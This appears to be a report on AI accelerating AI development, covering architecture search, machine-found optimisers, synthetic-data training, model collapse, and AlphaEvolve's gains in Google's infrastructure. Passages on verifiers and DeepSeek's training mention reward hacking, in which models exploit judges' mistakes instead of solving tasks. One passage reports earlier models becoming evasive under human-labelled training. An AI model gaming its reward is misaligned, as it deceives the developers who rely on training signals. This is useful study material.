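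ASI-Arch ran 1,773 small experiments on network architectures, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet, a human-designed linear-attention network. The team retrained about 150 of them with 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art at that size. They then trained five with 1.3 billion parameters. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU hours, which is little compute by the standards of frontier developers.

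The best of the five scored 0.97 percentage points above DeltaNet in average accuracy, nearly three times the 0.34-point gain of Mamba2, the strongest human-designed competitor in the comparison. But Gated DeltaNet, a human-designed refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below the original, so gaps of this size may not be a reliable guide to which design is better. The five gained an average of 0.77 points on benchmarks that the search had used and 0.29 on new ones. Xu and colleagues take the gain on new benchmarks as evidence that the search had not merely overfitted the ones it used, but the drop is also what one would expect if it had overfitted them somewhat.

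The new designs also processed 18% to 32% fewer tokens per second in training than DeltaNet, and their peak memory use was 42% to 99% higher. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so part of the accuracy gain may come from more computation. A developer with a fixed number of chips could have trained DeltaNet on more text in the same time.

Xu and colleagues also report that the number of state-of-the-art designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments, and infer that more compute reliably produces more discoveries. But the count includes every design that meets a fixed threshold. Once the system has found one good design, it can keep adding to the count with variations on it, even if the best result hardly improves. In other data from the same project, the average quality of the top 50 designs was still rising late in the search, which is better evidence of progress.

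Few of the ideas were new. The team had a language model classify the origin of each design's components, and it attributed 52% to the human literature, 38% to the system's own earlier experiments and 10% to original ideas. Among the 105 best designs, the original share was about 7%. These designs mostly recombined familiar parts, such as gates that control how much information passes through. Such recombination can still be useful research, and human researchers do a lot of it.

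*ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends the approach to training data and training algorithms. Its architecture results have the same totals as the earlier work, 1,773 rounds and 105 designs that beat DeltaNet, so they aren't an independent replication.

A newer experiment used a stricter comparison. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model from OpenAI, different scientific backgrounds and a shared budget of 80 attempts. They trained every design with the same total computation, so designs that needed more computation per token trained on less text. They also rejected any design that took at least 1.2 times as long per training step as the baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2).

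The winning design, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), adds a second memory to GDN2. GDN2 stores information in a matrix, and what it retrieves depends on the query. CFDN's second memory is a vector that contributes the same context to every query. CFDN updates the vector first, then updates the matrix to correct the remaining error. Several agents contributed to the design. One introduced the vector, and another, with a background in adaptive filtering, rescaled the corrections. A later version updated the matrix before the vector. It predicted text better but did worse on the other tests, so another agent reversed the order.

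The search used models with 150 million parameters, and the team then tested the winner at 1.3 billion. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The other rows are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | GDN2, 150M | CFDN, 150M | GDN2, 1.3B | CFDN, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Perplexity on LAMBADA | 54.74 | 52.33 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
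| Common-sense questions | 43.60 | 43.29 | 52.65 | 54.53 |
| Finding facts planted in a text | 25.79 | 29.76 | 66.86 | 67.29 |
| Finding facts in real documents | not tested | not tested | 32.52 | 33.41 |

CFDN beats GDN2 on every test at the larger size, which is good evidence that the agents found a real improvement. The margins are less stable. On finding planted facts, the score rose from 29% to 50% in the simplified test used during the search, but in the full test the gain was four points at the small size and less than half a point at the large one. Two older human-designed networks also beat GDN2 on some of the other tests. CFDN leads the best of them by about 0.6 points on common-sense questions and 0.2 on real documents.

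The choice of score changed what the agents found. When Liu and colleagues repeated the search with text prediction as the only goal, the winner had a much lower perplexity on LAMBADA (46.40) but did worse than CFDN on the three other tests run at that size. An automated search can be very good at improving a score, but someone still has to decide whether that score measures the right thing.

### Optimisers found by machine

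After each batch of data, training computes a gradient for every parameter, which measures how the error would change if that parameter increased slightly. The simplest optimiser moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error. AdamW, long the standard for language models, divides a running average of recent gradients by a measure of their typical size, which evens out the steps.

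One way to automate the design of an optimiser is to replace its formula with a neural network. In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained such a network to choose the updates for other networks. They reported that it usually beat AdamW, even when AdamW was tuned with a thousand trials on each problem. On 14% of tasks, it trained networks more than 16 times faster than AdamW's predecessor, Adam, with a tuned learning rate (the size of each step).

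Training VeLO itself took 4,000 TPU-months (TPUs are Google's AI chips), according to the evaluation *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023). That much compute is justified only if the optimiser works on many problems it wasn't trained on. VeLO also needs the number of steps in a training run to be set in advance, which is awkward if a developer wants to extend a run that is going well. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, argue that optimisers of this kind are typically trained on small tasks and struggle with much larger models and much longer training runs.

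Another search looked for an optimiser in the form of a short program that people could read. It started with AdamW and inserted, deleted or altered single lines, choosing from 45 mathematical functions. Each candidate was used to train a small model for at most 20 minutes on one chip. The full search used about 3,000 TPU-days, roughly a fortieth of the chip time used to train VeLO, though the chips may not be comparable.

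The best of more than two million random programs was still much worse than AdamW. The evolutionary search also beat both random search and a search that only tuned AdamW's constants, even though each of those had four times as much compute. This result may differ from Li and Talwalkar's because of the search space. Random search can do well when people have built the space so that most designs in it work, but almost none of the programs in this space were any good.

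The result was Lion, short for "EvoLved Sign Momentum". For each parameter w, it keeps one running average of past gradients, m. With g as the newest gradient, s as the step size and d as the strength of weight decay (a pull towards zero that keeps parameters small), each update has three steps:

c = 0.9 × m + 0.1 × g

new w = w − s × (sign(c) + d × w)

new m = 0.99 × m + 0.01 × g

The sign function returns +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. Suppose the running average m is 0.1 and the newest gradient g is −0.3. Then c is 0.09 − 0.03 = 0.06, its sign is +1, and the parameter decreases by the step size s, apart from weight decay. The newest gradient alone would have increased the parameter, but the running average outweighs it. The step would have been the same size if c had been 60, because Lion uses only the sign of c. The running average then changes slightly, to 0.096.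 Lion needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one average per parameter instead of two.

People still had a lot to do. The team removed redundant lines and unnecessary functions from the raw program, partly by hand. Some candidates also kept improving on the small tasks while getting worse on larger ones. This happened early in half of 50 searches, so the team retested promising programs on tasks ten and then a hundred times larger. Even those were far smaller than the real targets, which could be more than 10,000 times the size of the original tasks. Results also varied so much between repeated searches that the team ran several from the same starting point. This variation is a reason for caution about comparisons that rest on a single run of each search method.

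Chen, Liang and colleagues reported that Lion cut the compute for pre-training an image model by up to a factor of five, and for some language models by up to a factor of two. The largest language savings came when training on relatively small academic datasets. When they trained models of up to 7.5 billion parameters on a much larger collection of text, Lion predicted text no better than the standard optimiser they compared it with, although its average benchmark scores were somewhat higher. The researchers consider text prediction arguably the more reliable measure.

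### What remains after the baseline has been tuned

How fast a new optimiser looks depends on how well the old one was tuned. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, showed that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe for AdamW could double the optimiser's speed on a model with 100 million parameters. Researchers had claimed the same twofold speed-up for several new optimisers.

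The study compared AdamW with ten alternatives, including Lion, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For the smaller models, the researchers adjusted each optimiser's settings one at a time until nothing improved, then used the results to predict good settings for the largest. To reach a given level of error, AdamW would need at most about 1.4 times as much text as any alternative. The fastest alternatives were Muon, SOAP and Kron, which treat a layer's parameters as a matrix instead of adjusting each one separately. Of these three, the researchers tested only Muon and SOAP at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, AdamW would need only about 1.1 times as much text as either, and Muon's average benchmark score was no better than AdamW's.

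Lion roughly matched AdamW, with a slowdown of at most 5%, which was far short of the large savings reported in its original paper. It fell further behind as models grew. The result is still useful because Lion needs less memory. A second comparison, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), also found that Lion scaled poorly. Methods like Lion had beaten AdamW on smaller models when each update used a large batch of data, but they lost this advantage at 720 million parameters.

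In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute the decline with scale for the matrix methods, attributing it to settings that were wrong for the larger models. When they adjusted the learning rate and weight decay to model size, using rules derived partly from theory, Muon, SOAP and the older Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With incorrect scaling, the advantage quickly disappeared.

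A model's error falls so slowly as compute rises that, Qiu and colleagues estimate, a 2% difference in error can correspond to a 40% difference in compute. An imperfect setting can therefore create or hide a 1.4-fold speed-up in these comparisons. Neither team tested models larger than 1.4 billion parameters, so the size of the gain at the frontier is still uncertain.

The dispute doesn't strengthen the case for Lion, because the optimisers that Qiu and colleagues defend were designed by people. The search that produced Lion could hardly have found them because, as Chen, Liang and colleagues acknowledge, its 45 functions did not include those needed to build advanced methods such as Shampoo, which inspired SOAP and Muon. The comparison with random search showed that evolution was finding good programs within the search space, but it could not show that a better family of methods lay outside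 it.

A later search, *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), also arrived at updates based on the sign of the gradient, which suggests that Lion was not just a lucky find. But it tested candidates in runs of only 500 steps, which may favour optimisers that react quickly to recent gradients. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimisers can reverse before training ends.

### From a better component to a better searcher

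Google uses Lion in a system that predicts which search advertisements people will click, according to Chen, Liang and colleagues, most of whom worked there. The system is commercially important, but it doesn't help design the next optimiser. In 2025, Wen and colleagues identified Kimi K2 as the notable exception to the use of AdamW among large language models. It uses a variant of Muon, which humans designed. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report that a developer has used their architectures in a released model, though frontier companies may use components they found by search without announcing it.

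Developers would also need to adopt the results of automated search often for it to speed up progress noticeably. If pre-training efficiency triples every year, the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues used, a lasting 1.4-fold gain is worth just under four months of progress and a 1.1-fold gain about one month. These gains would have to be in addition to those that researchers would have found anyway.

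None of these experiments closes the loop. That would happen if a developer used a newly found architecture to build a stronger language model, and that model then searched better than its predecessor. ASI-Arch used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 to design its networks, and the largest networks had 1.3 billion parameters and were probably far too small to take over the search. Weston and Foerster classify architecture search separately from recursive self-improvement and describe it as leaving the training data fixed.

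Agents can improve in a limited sense during a single search. Liu and colleagues' agents kept private notes on their earlier work, and the best design scored 1.04 on the team's combined measure with those notes but 0.56 without them. Removing the agents' scientific backgrounds lowered the best score from 1.04 to 0.54, and giving every agent equal turns lowered it to 0.76. These comparisons appear to rest on one search per condition. GPT-6 Astra did not change during the search, so the agents learned about the problem without becoming a better model.

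Xu and colleagues came a little closer to improving the searcher when they had GPT-5.5 prepare the library of research findings, a job people had done before. The best design scored 2.55 in the run with the AI-made library, and 2.52 and 2.43 in two runs with the human-made one. The difference between the libraries is smaller than the difference between the two runs with the same library, so AI replaced some of the human preparation without measurably improving the search.

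## Experiments in training models on prompts, answers and judgements written by models

As far as developers have disclosed, few released models use architectures found by search. Training on data written by models is far more common. Weston and Foerster call synthetic data and AI judges standard building blocks for frontier models. Using such data also comes closer to recursive self-improvement, because a developer can train the next language model directly on the output of the last. But that output includes the earlier model's mistakes, so the developer needs some way to separate good output from bad.

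### What human text and human judgement cost

Developers collected most of their training text from the public internet at almost no cost. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) argues that fair pay for the people who wrote it would be the largest expense in building a model. The supply of public human text is also finite, and Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast in *Will we run out of data?* that, on current trends, training sets will match the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

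Later stages of training need material that the internet doesn't supply in bulk, such as instructions paired with good answers. They also need judgements about which answers are better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the main model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The method takes advantage of the fact that recognising a good answer is easier than writing one.

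*RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated in 2023 that a comparison cost $0.67 from a human and $0.06 from a model. Lambert's book on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that in 2026 a human comparison cost about $1 or more, and a judgement from a model such as GPT-4o less than a cent. On these estimates, the human price rose from about 11 times the model price to at least 100 times.

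### Self-Instruct, step by step

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) was an early paper showing how a model could write most of its own instruction data. The experiments used GPT-3, which had been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

1. The team wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example.
2. They showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time, usually six from people and two from its own earlier output, and had it write new ones.
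3. GPT-3 then decided whether each new task was a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers.
4. It wrote examples for the task. For most tasks it wrote the input first and then the output. For classification it chose the answer first, because otherwise the examples were lopsided. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for instance, it mostly wrote correct sentences.
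5. A program discarded instructions that overlapped too much with existing ones, as well as duplicate, contradictory or badly sized examples. The rest joined the pool, and the cycle began again.

This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked a sample of 200 and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable and 54% of the examples were valid in every respect.

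The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on this data anyway. On 119 unfamiliar tasks, its score for overlap with the reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human-written data and private user data, scored 40.8.

Data with so many errors could help this much because the original GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point. Even a partly wrong example can teach a model to address the request and then stop. Much of the gain therefore probably came from making existing ability usable. The gain also levelled off quickly. In human ratings of answers to 252 new tasks, Wang and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 16,000 instructions. Having a stronger model rewrite the outputs improved the result by 10%, so by that point better answers helped more than additional tasks.

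The original GPT-3 wrote all the data for the main experiment. The fine-tuned model did not then write a better dataset for a third model, so the experiment covered only one round of the loop.

### AI judgements in place of human ones

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human judgements about harm with about ten written principles. They started with an assistant trained with human feedback to be helpful, even when a request was harmful.

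In the first stage, the assistant answers prompts that crowdworkers wrote to provoke harmful replies. It criticises its answer according to one of the principles and rewrites it, sometimes repeatedly. In one example, the assistant suggests an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, then criticises this as an invasion of privacy and rewrites the answer to advise against it. A pre-trained model learns from the final rewrites. In the second stage, that model writes two answers to each prompt, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle. A preference model learns from these choices and supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

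Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels for harm. Part of the advantage may come from a change in the crowdworkers' instructions. Earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers, and the models trained on their labels became evasive. In the new comparison, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. People still supplied the principles, the provocative prompts and all the labels for helpfulness.

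Later studies suggest that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026). AI feedback has been less reliable when the judge must solve a problem to know which answer is right. *HRLAIF* (2024) found that basic AI labels were significantly less accurate on problem-solving prompts than on open questions.

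Lambert describes human preferences as noisy but not very biased, and AI preferences as consistent but biased. For example, models tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models. Collecting more labels averages out noise but not consistent bias, which the trained model then learns. This may be one reason frontier developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

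### Reasoning that leads to the right answer

If a question has a known answer, a program can judge the model's response. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this to teach GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, to reason about common-sense questions. They gave it ten worked examples and had it write out its reasoning and an answer for each of 9,741 multiple-choice questions. They kept the reasoning that led to the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and had the improved model try the questions again.

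This loop eventually stalls because the model learns nothing from questions it never gets right. When the model failed a question, Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked it to reason towards that answer, and left the hint out of the training example.

With these hints, the model reached 72.5% after several rounds, almost the same as the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. GPT-J scored 60.0% when trained to answer without reasoning, and 36.6% with a few worked examples and no training.

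People still had to supply the answers. The check also covers only the final answer, and a random guess on a question with five options is right a fifth of the time, so some bad reasoning passes.

V-STaR, a successor to STaR, also learns from failures, using both right and wrong solutions to train a separate verifier. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports accuracy gains of 4% to 17% on mathematics and coding tests. But according to *EpiCaR* (2026), STaR's approach often makes a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right.

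In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported a much larger experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model R1-Zero trained by reinforcement learning without any human examples of reasoning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program compared the mathematical results with known answers or ran the code against tests. Each answer then received a score relative to the others in its group:

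score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right answers score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same reward, so the question provides no training signal, which is the same limit that stalled STaR.

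Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and produced about 5.3 million answers. This amounted to 1.6 passes through the training set, which implies that the set contained about 208,000 questions. Accuracy on single attempts at AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is strong evidence that a model can improve through its own attempts, although it still needed questions with checkable answers.

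### What a verifier adds

A model that gets a question right a quarter of the time has some of the ability it needs, but no reliable way to tell its good attempts from its bad ones. A verifier helps separate them. A perfect verifier would turn a set of answers that is 25% correct into a training set that is 100% correct. Without a verifier, the model trains on the same mixture of right and wrong answers it already produces.

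Mistakes by the verifier matter most on hard questions, where the model has most to learn. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer but also a fifth of the wrong ones. If the model is right 25% of the time, 62.5% of the accepted answers are correct. If it is right 1% of the time, fewer than 5% of the accepted answers are correct.

During training, a model can learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes instead of solving the task, a problem known as reward hacking. DeepSeek saw this when neural networks acted as judges in large training runs, so it used fixed rules to judge answers in mathematics, code and logic.

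### Models that set their own problems

A loop with a fixed set of questions runs out of useful ones as the model improves. Several newer systems therefore have models write the questions too. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al., 2025) uses one model to propose programming problems and solve them, and runs the code to check both. Weston and Foerster cite it as an example of self-challenging. They list the open issues as the quality and variety of the tasks, and whether the skills carry over to other tasks. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to longer tasks, with rewards made up of parts that can be checked separately.

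R-Zero, another system from 2025, has no external check of this kind. It trains two copies of a model, a challenger and a solver, and rewards the challenger for questions on which the solver is unsure. It estimates that uncertainty from how often the solver's answers to the same question agree, so it cannot detect a mistake that the solver makes every time. According to *SPADE* (2026), R-Zero's gains level off after a few rounds.

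These methods usually start with a model that has already learned from human text. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) instead started with two untrained networks. A generator wrote programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and a learner tried to predict the programs' output. The learner's predictions of natural data improved steadily with more compute, although neither network had trained on any. They call the work an initial proof of concept. This improvement doesn't show that the method could match training on human text at an affordable cost.

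### Distillation and R1's smaller students

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). DeepSeek, for example, used its R1 model to teach smaller models. It had built R1 because the reasoning of an earlier model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed languages. To train R1, DeepSeek used thousands of conversational examples, further reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on selected outputs.

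R1 has 671 billion parameters. The students were existing Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, about 0.2% to 10% of R1's size. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the Qwen students trained on about 800,000 samples curated with R1. They learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning of their own.

DeepSeek found that the students did better than small models it had trained directly with reinforcement learning. The two largest students, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, also beat OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and mathematics, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). A likely reason is that a small model seldom solves a hard problem by itself, so a verifier has few correct attempts to reward. The teacher supplies solutions that the student wouldn't have found.

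A weakness of imitation is that the student trains on the teacher's text but in use has to continue its own, including its mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each token, so the student also gets guidance on how to continue after its own mistakes. Lambert gives the score as the logarithm of the teacher's probability for that token minus the logarithm of the student's. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 60% and the student gives it 30%, the score is ln 2, or about +0.69, and training makes the token more likely.

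Distillation mostly transfers existing abilities from one model to another. It can help a developer build cheaper models or help a follower catch up by training on the outputs of a leader's model, a practice that has led to accusations and bans. Two variants could also help at the frontier, one of which combines the abilities of several specialist teacher models, for example in mathematics and coding, in a single student model.

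The other method trains a model to match a copy of itself that has been given extra information. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used it for its Composer 2.5 model. A judge looked for common bugs in the model's attempts and inserted hints, and the model learned to write what it would have written with the hints, even when they were absent. Like STaR's hints, this allows a model to improve without a stronger teacher, but the extra information still has to be right.

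### Model collapse and the reply to it

Repeatedly training models on unselected model output can make them worse, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. The models first lose the rare parts of the original data and may eventually produce only a narrow range of outputs that barely resemble that data.

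Rare facts can disappear by chance alone when models train on text written by earlier models. If each text a model writes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fact, there is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 texts will contain it. The next model then can't learn the fact from those texts, and neither can its successors.

To test this on language models, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text. Each generation then wrote a replacement dataset of the same size to train the next. Perplexity rose from 20 to 28 when later generations saw none of the original text. The damage was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original, although those models made ten passes through the data instead of five.

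Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories, then had each generation of models write a new collection. Prediction error rose when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the team added them to all the earlier stories. The larger dataset doesn't fully explain this, since models trained on an equally large but entirely synthetic dataset still deteriorated, though more slowly.

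A simplified mathematical model shows why. If each generation's output replaces the earlier data, the error after n generations is n times that of the first. If the data accumulate, generation i adds an error proportional to 1/i², because each generation's output is a smaller share of the total than the last. The total error is then proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, so it never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first generation, however long the process runs.

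This reassurance has limits. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original children's stories, so the "real" data was already synthetic. In a similar experiment with images of faces, quality still declined slowly even when the data accumulated. Recursive self-improvement also requires models to get better with every generation, which is a much stronger result than avoiding collapse.

Some of the continuing disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model avoids collapse if its error stays within a limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which a model has collapsed if its error is significantly larger than it would be after training on the same amount of natural data. A training process can meet the first standard without meeting this one. That helps explain how *Context Collapse*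 (2026) can cite a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data may stop a model from improving further, yet conclude that careful accumulation avoids catastrophe.

Keeping real data in training sets is also becoming harder. Synthetic text has already spread to websites, benchmarks and even the work of people paid to label data. Developers can keep older collections, but those contain nothing about recent events.

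Selecting training examples is another defence against model collapse. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), each round adds only examples that a strong labeller has answered, and every new model starts from the same base model, so errors don't build up in the parameters. Lambert thinks collapse is mainly a danger when models train on unfiltered, repetitive output from a single model, and that real data, varied teacher models and strong filters largely prevent it.

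### Fields without a reliable check

No program can decide whether an essay is good or a research plan is wise. Instead, a model can write a rubric, a list of criteria, for each prompt, and a judge model can apply it. If the prompt asks for five mysterious artefacts for a museum exhibition, the rubric may require exactly five artefacts from different cultures and language that arouses curiosity. The first criterion is almost as easy to check as a sum, while the second is a matter of taste. Lambert considers it established that training with rubrics improves models' scientific reasoning and factual accuracy.

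Other methods remove the judge but keep a reference answer already known to be good, and reward reasoning that makes the model assign that answer a higher probability. *G-Zero* (2026) attempts self-play on open-ended tasks without external verifiers, but warns that filtering is still essential because training on unfiltered synthetic output risks collapse.

To train R1 to be helpful, DeepSeek built a reward model from 66,000 pairs of answers that its earlier model V3 had compared. V3 compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order, to reduce the bias towards whichever came first. DeepSeek still used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because training longer with them could lead to reward hacking.

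Removing all outside checks has worked poorly. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that models revising their own text usually stop improving within a few rounds, and that faulty self-criticism can reinforce their mistakes. This fits Cunningham and colleagues' prediction that acceleration would come sooner in software and mathematics than in messier fields.

### Synthetic data in current models

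Public accounts of recent models show that these methods have become common. Lambert lists Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the leading models that used newer forms of distillation, and says Anthropic uses Constitutional AI for its Claude models. NVIDIA has combined human preferences with AI feedback in its work on Nemotron models.

Public datasets have grown quickly too. Alpaca, an instruction dataset from 2023, had about 10 million tokens. OpenThoughts 3, a synthetic reasoning dataset from 2025, has around 10 billion. These figures cover only public post-training data, so we can't tell from them what share of a frontier model's full training data came from other models.

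Models have replaced people unevenly. They now write most instruction answers better than people can at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. According to Lambert, people are still needed to write benchmarks and establish which answers are true at the limits of what models can do.

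## Systems in use: data-centre energy, job scheduling, chips and training code

AI also helps build the next models by improving the data centres, chips and code used to train and run them. These improvements are often easier to check than synthetic data, because energy use and running time are directly measurable. But the company that owns the equipment usually does the measuring.

### Cooling

Servers turn electricity into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) described a system that recommended settings for this equipment to Google's staff. The team trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict a site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the whole building's energy use divided by that of its computers. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure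 over the next hour to keep the recommendations within safe limits.

In a test at one live data centre, the system cut cooling energy by 40%. The published graph covers a typical day, on which power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of total energy to computing energy, fell when staff turned the recommendations on and rose when they turned them off. The 40% saving reduced overhead, the energy a building uses beyond what its computers need, by 15%, because overhead also includes electrical losses and other non-cooling uses. eWeek's *Google Taps AI to Cut Energy Used to Cool Its Data Centers* (2016) misreported this as a 15% cut in overall energy use. A data centre with a PUE of 1.12 uses 12 units of overhead for every 100 units of computing, so cutting its overhead by 15% would save 1.8 units out of 112, or 1.6% of the total.

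Staff found that carrying out the algorithm's cooling recommendations took too much effort. By August 2018 Google had given the algorithm direct control of cooling at several data centres, MIT Technology Review reported in *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that the system reads the sensors every five minutes, predicts the effects of possible actions and discards any that are uncertain or unsafe. A local controller checks the chosen action again, and staff can take over at any time.

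Over nine months, the reported reduction in energy used per unit of cooling grew from 12% to about 30%. DeepMind had restricted the system to a narrow range of settings for safety, which may be why it saved less than the 40% saving in 2016. The comparison is weaker than a test that switches the system on and off, because the baseline was the sites' performance before AI control. Averaging over twelve months evens out seasonal differences, but not changes in equipment or workload.

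The best-controlled test took place outside data centres. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of a similar AI system at a university campus and a mixed-use commercial complex, run with Trane, a supplier of building controls. For three months at each site, the AI system and Trane's rule-based controller alternated daily. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling.

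The AI system used 9% less cooling-plant energy than Trane's controller at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept within the comfort limits about as often. Engineers had tuned Trane's controller before the trials, so the savings over an ordinary controller would probably be larger. The AI system needed a lot of human preparation, including 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the conditions it had to maintain. Its savings grew over time, but Luo and colleagues could not tell how much of the growth came from learning and how much from software fixes and cooler autumn weather.

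*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats these trials as field evidence rather than proof of a durable rollout. The trials don't refute Google's larger figures, since demand for cooling varies more in commercial buildings than in data centres. Energy savings help AI development only indirectly. If a site can't get more power, a 1.6% saving frees enough for about 1.6% more computers, but those computers don't improve the cooling system.

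### How AlphaEvolve works

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system of the same name, which uses a language model to improve programs in a loop. The user supplies a working program, even a crude one, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs and scores each version. AlphaEvolve then prompts the language model with earlier programs and their scores, and the model proposes changes to the code. The evaluator scores the new version, which goes into a database. Later prompts include good programs from the database, along with some unusual ones so that the search doesn't get stuck on a single idea.

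AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas quickly and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. It runs easy tests on new programs first, and only those that pass go on to tests that take more computation. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of suggestions from its language models and can change hundreds of lines of code, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions and could only change a single function of 10 to 20 lines.

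AlphaEvolve can only work on problems whose answers a machine can grade. This suits mathematics, where outsiders can also check the results. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. The approach isn't unique to Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same kind that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

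### Google's reported gains

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement of May 2025, lists four improvements to Google's own computing.

- **Scheduling.** AlphaEvolve wrote a short rule to help Borg, the system that assigns jobs to Google's machines. The rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide compute. It is readable code, so engineers can inspect and debug it.
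- **A training kernel.** AlphaEvolve found a better way to split a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones. This made a kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.
- **Attention.** It sped up FlashAttention, a kernel for the part of a transformer that relates words to one another, by up to 32.5%. Google described this as enabling future savings, so it may not have been in use at the time.
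- **A chip circuit.** It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for Google's TPU chips. Engineers added the change to the design of a forthcoming TPU after checks that the circuit still worked correctly. Google didn't report how much space or power this saved.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had moved from pilot tests to regular use in TPU design. In two days, it had found better rules for deciding what to discard from a cache (a small, fast memory), work that had previously taken people months. In Spanner, Google's database, it cut the data written to storage for each request by 20%. Its suggestions for compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, reduced the storage taken up by software by nearly 9%. Google also reported that a customer, the payments company Klarna, had doubled the training speed of one of its largest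 transformers.

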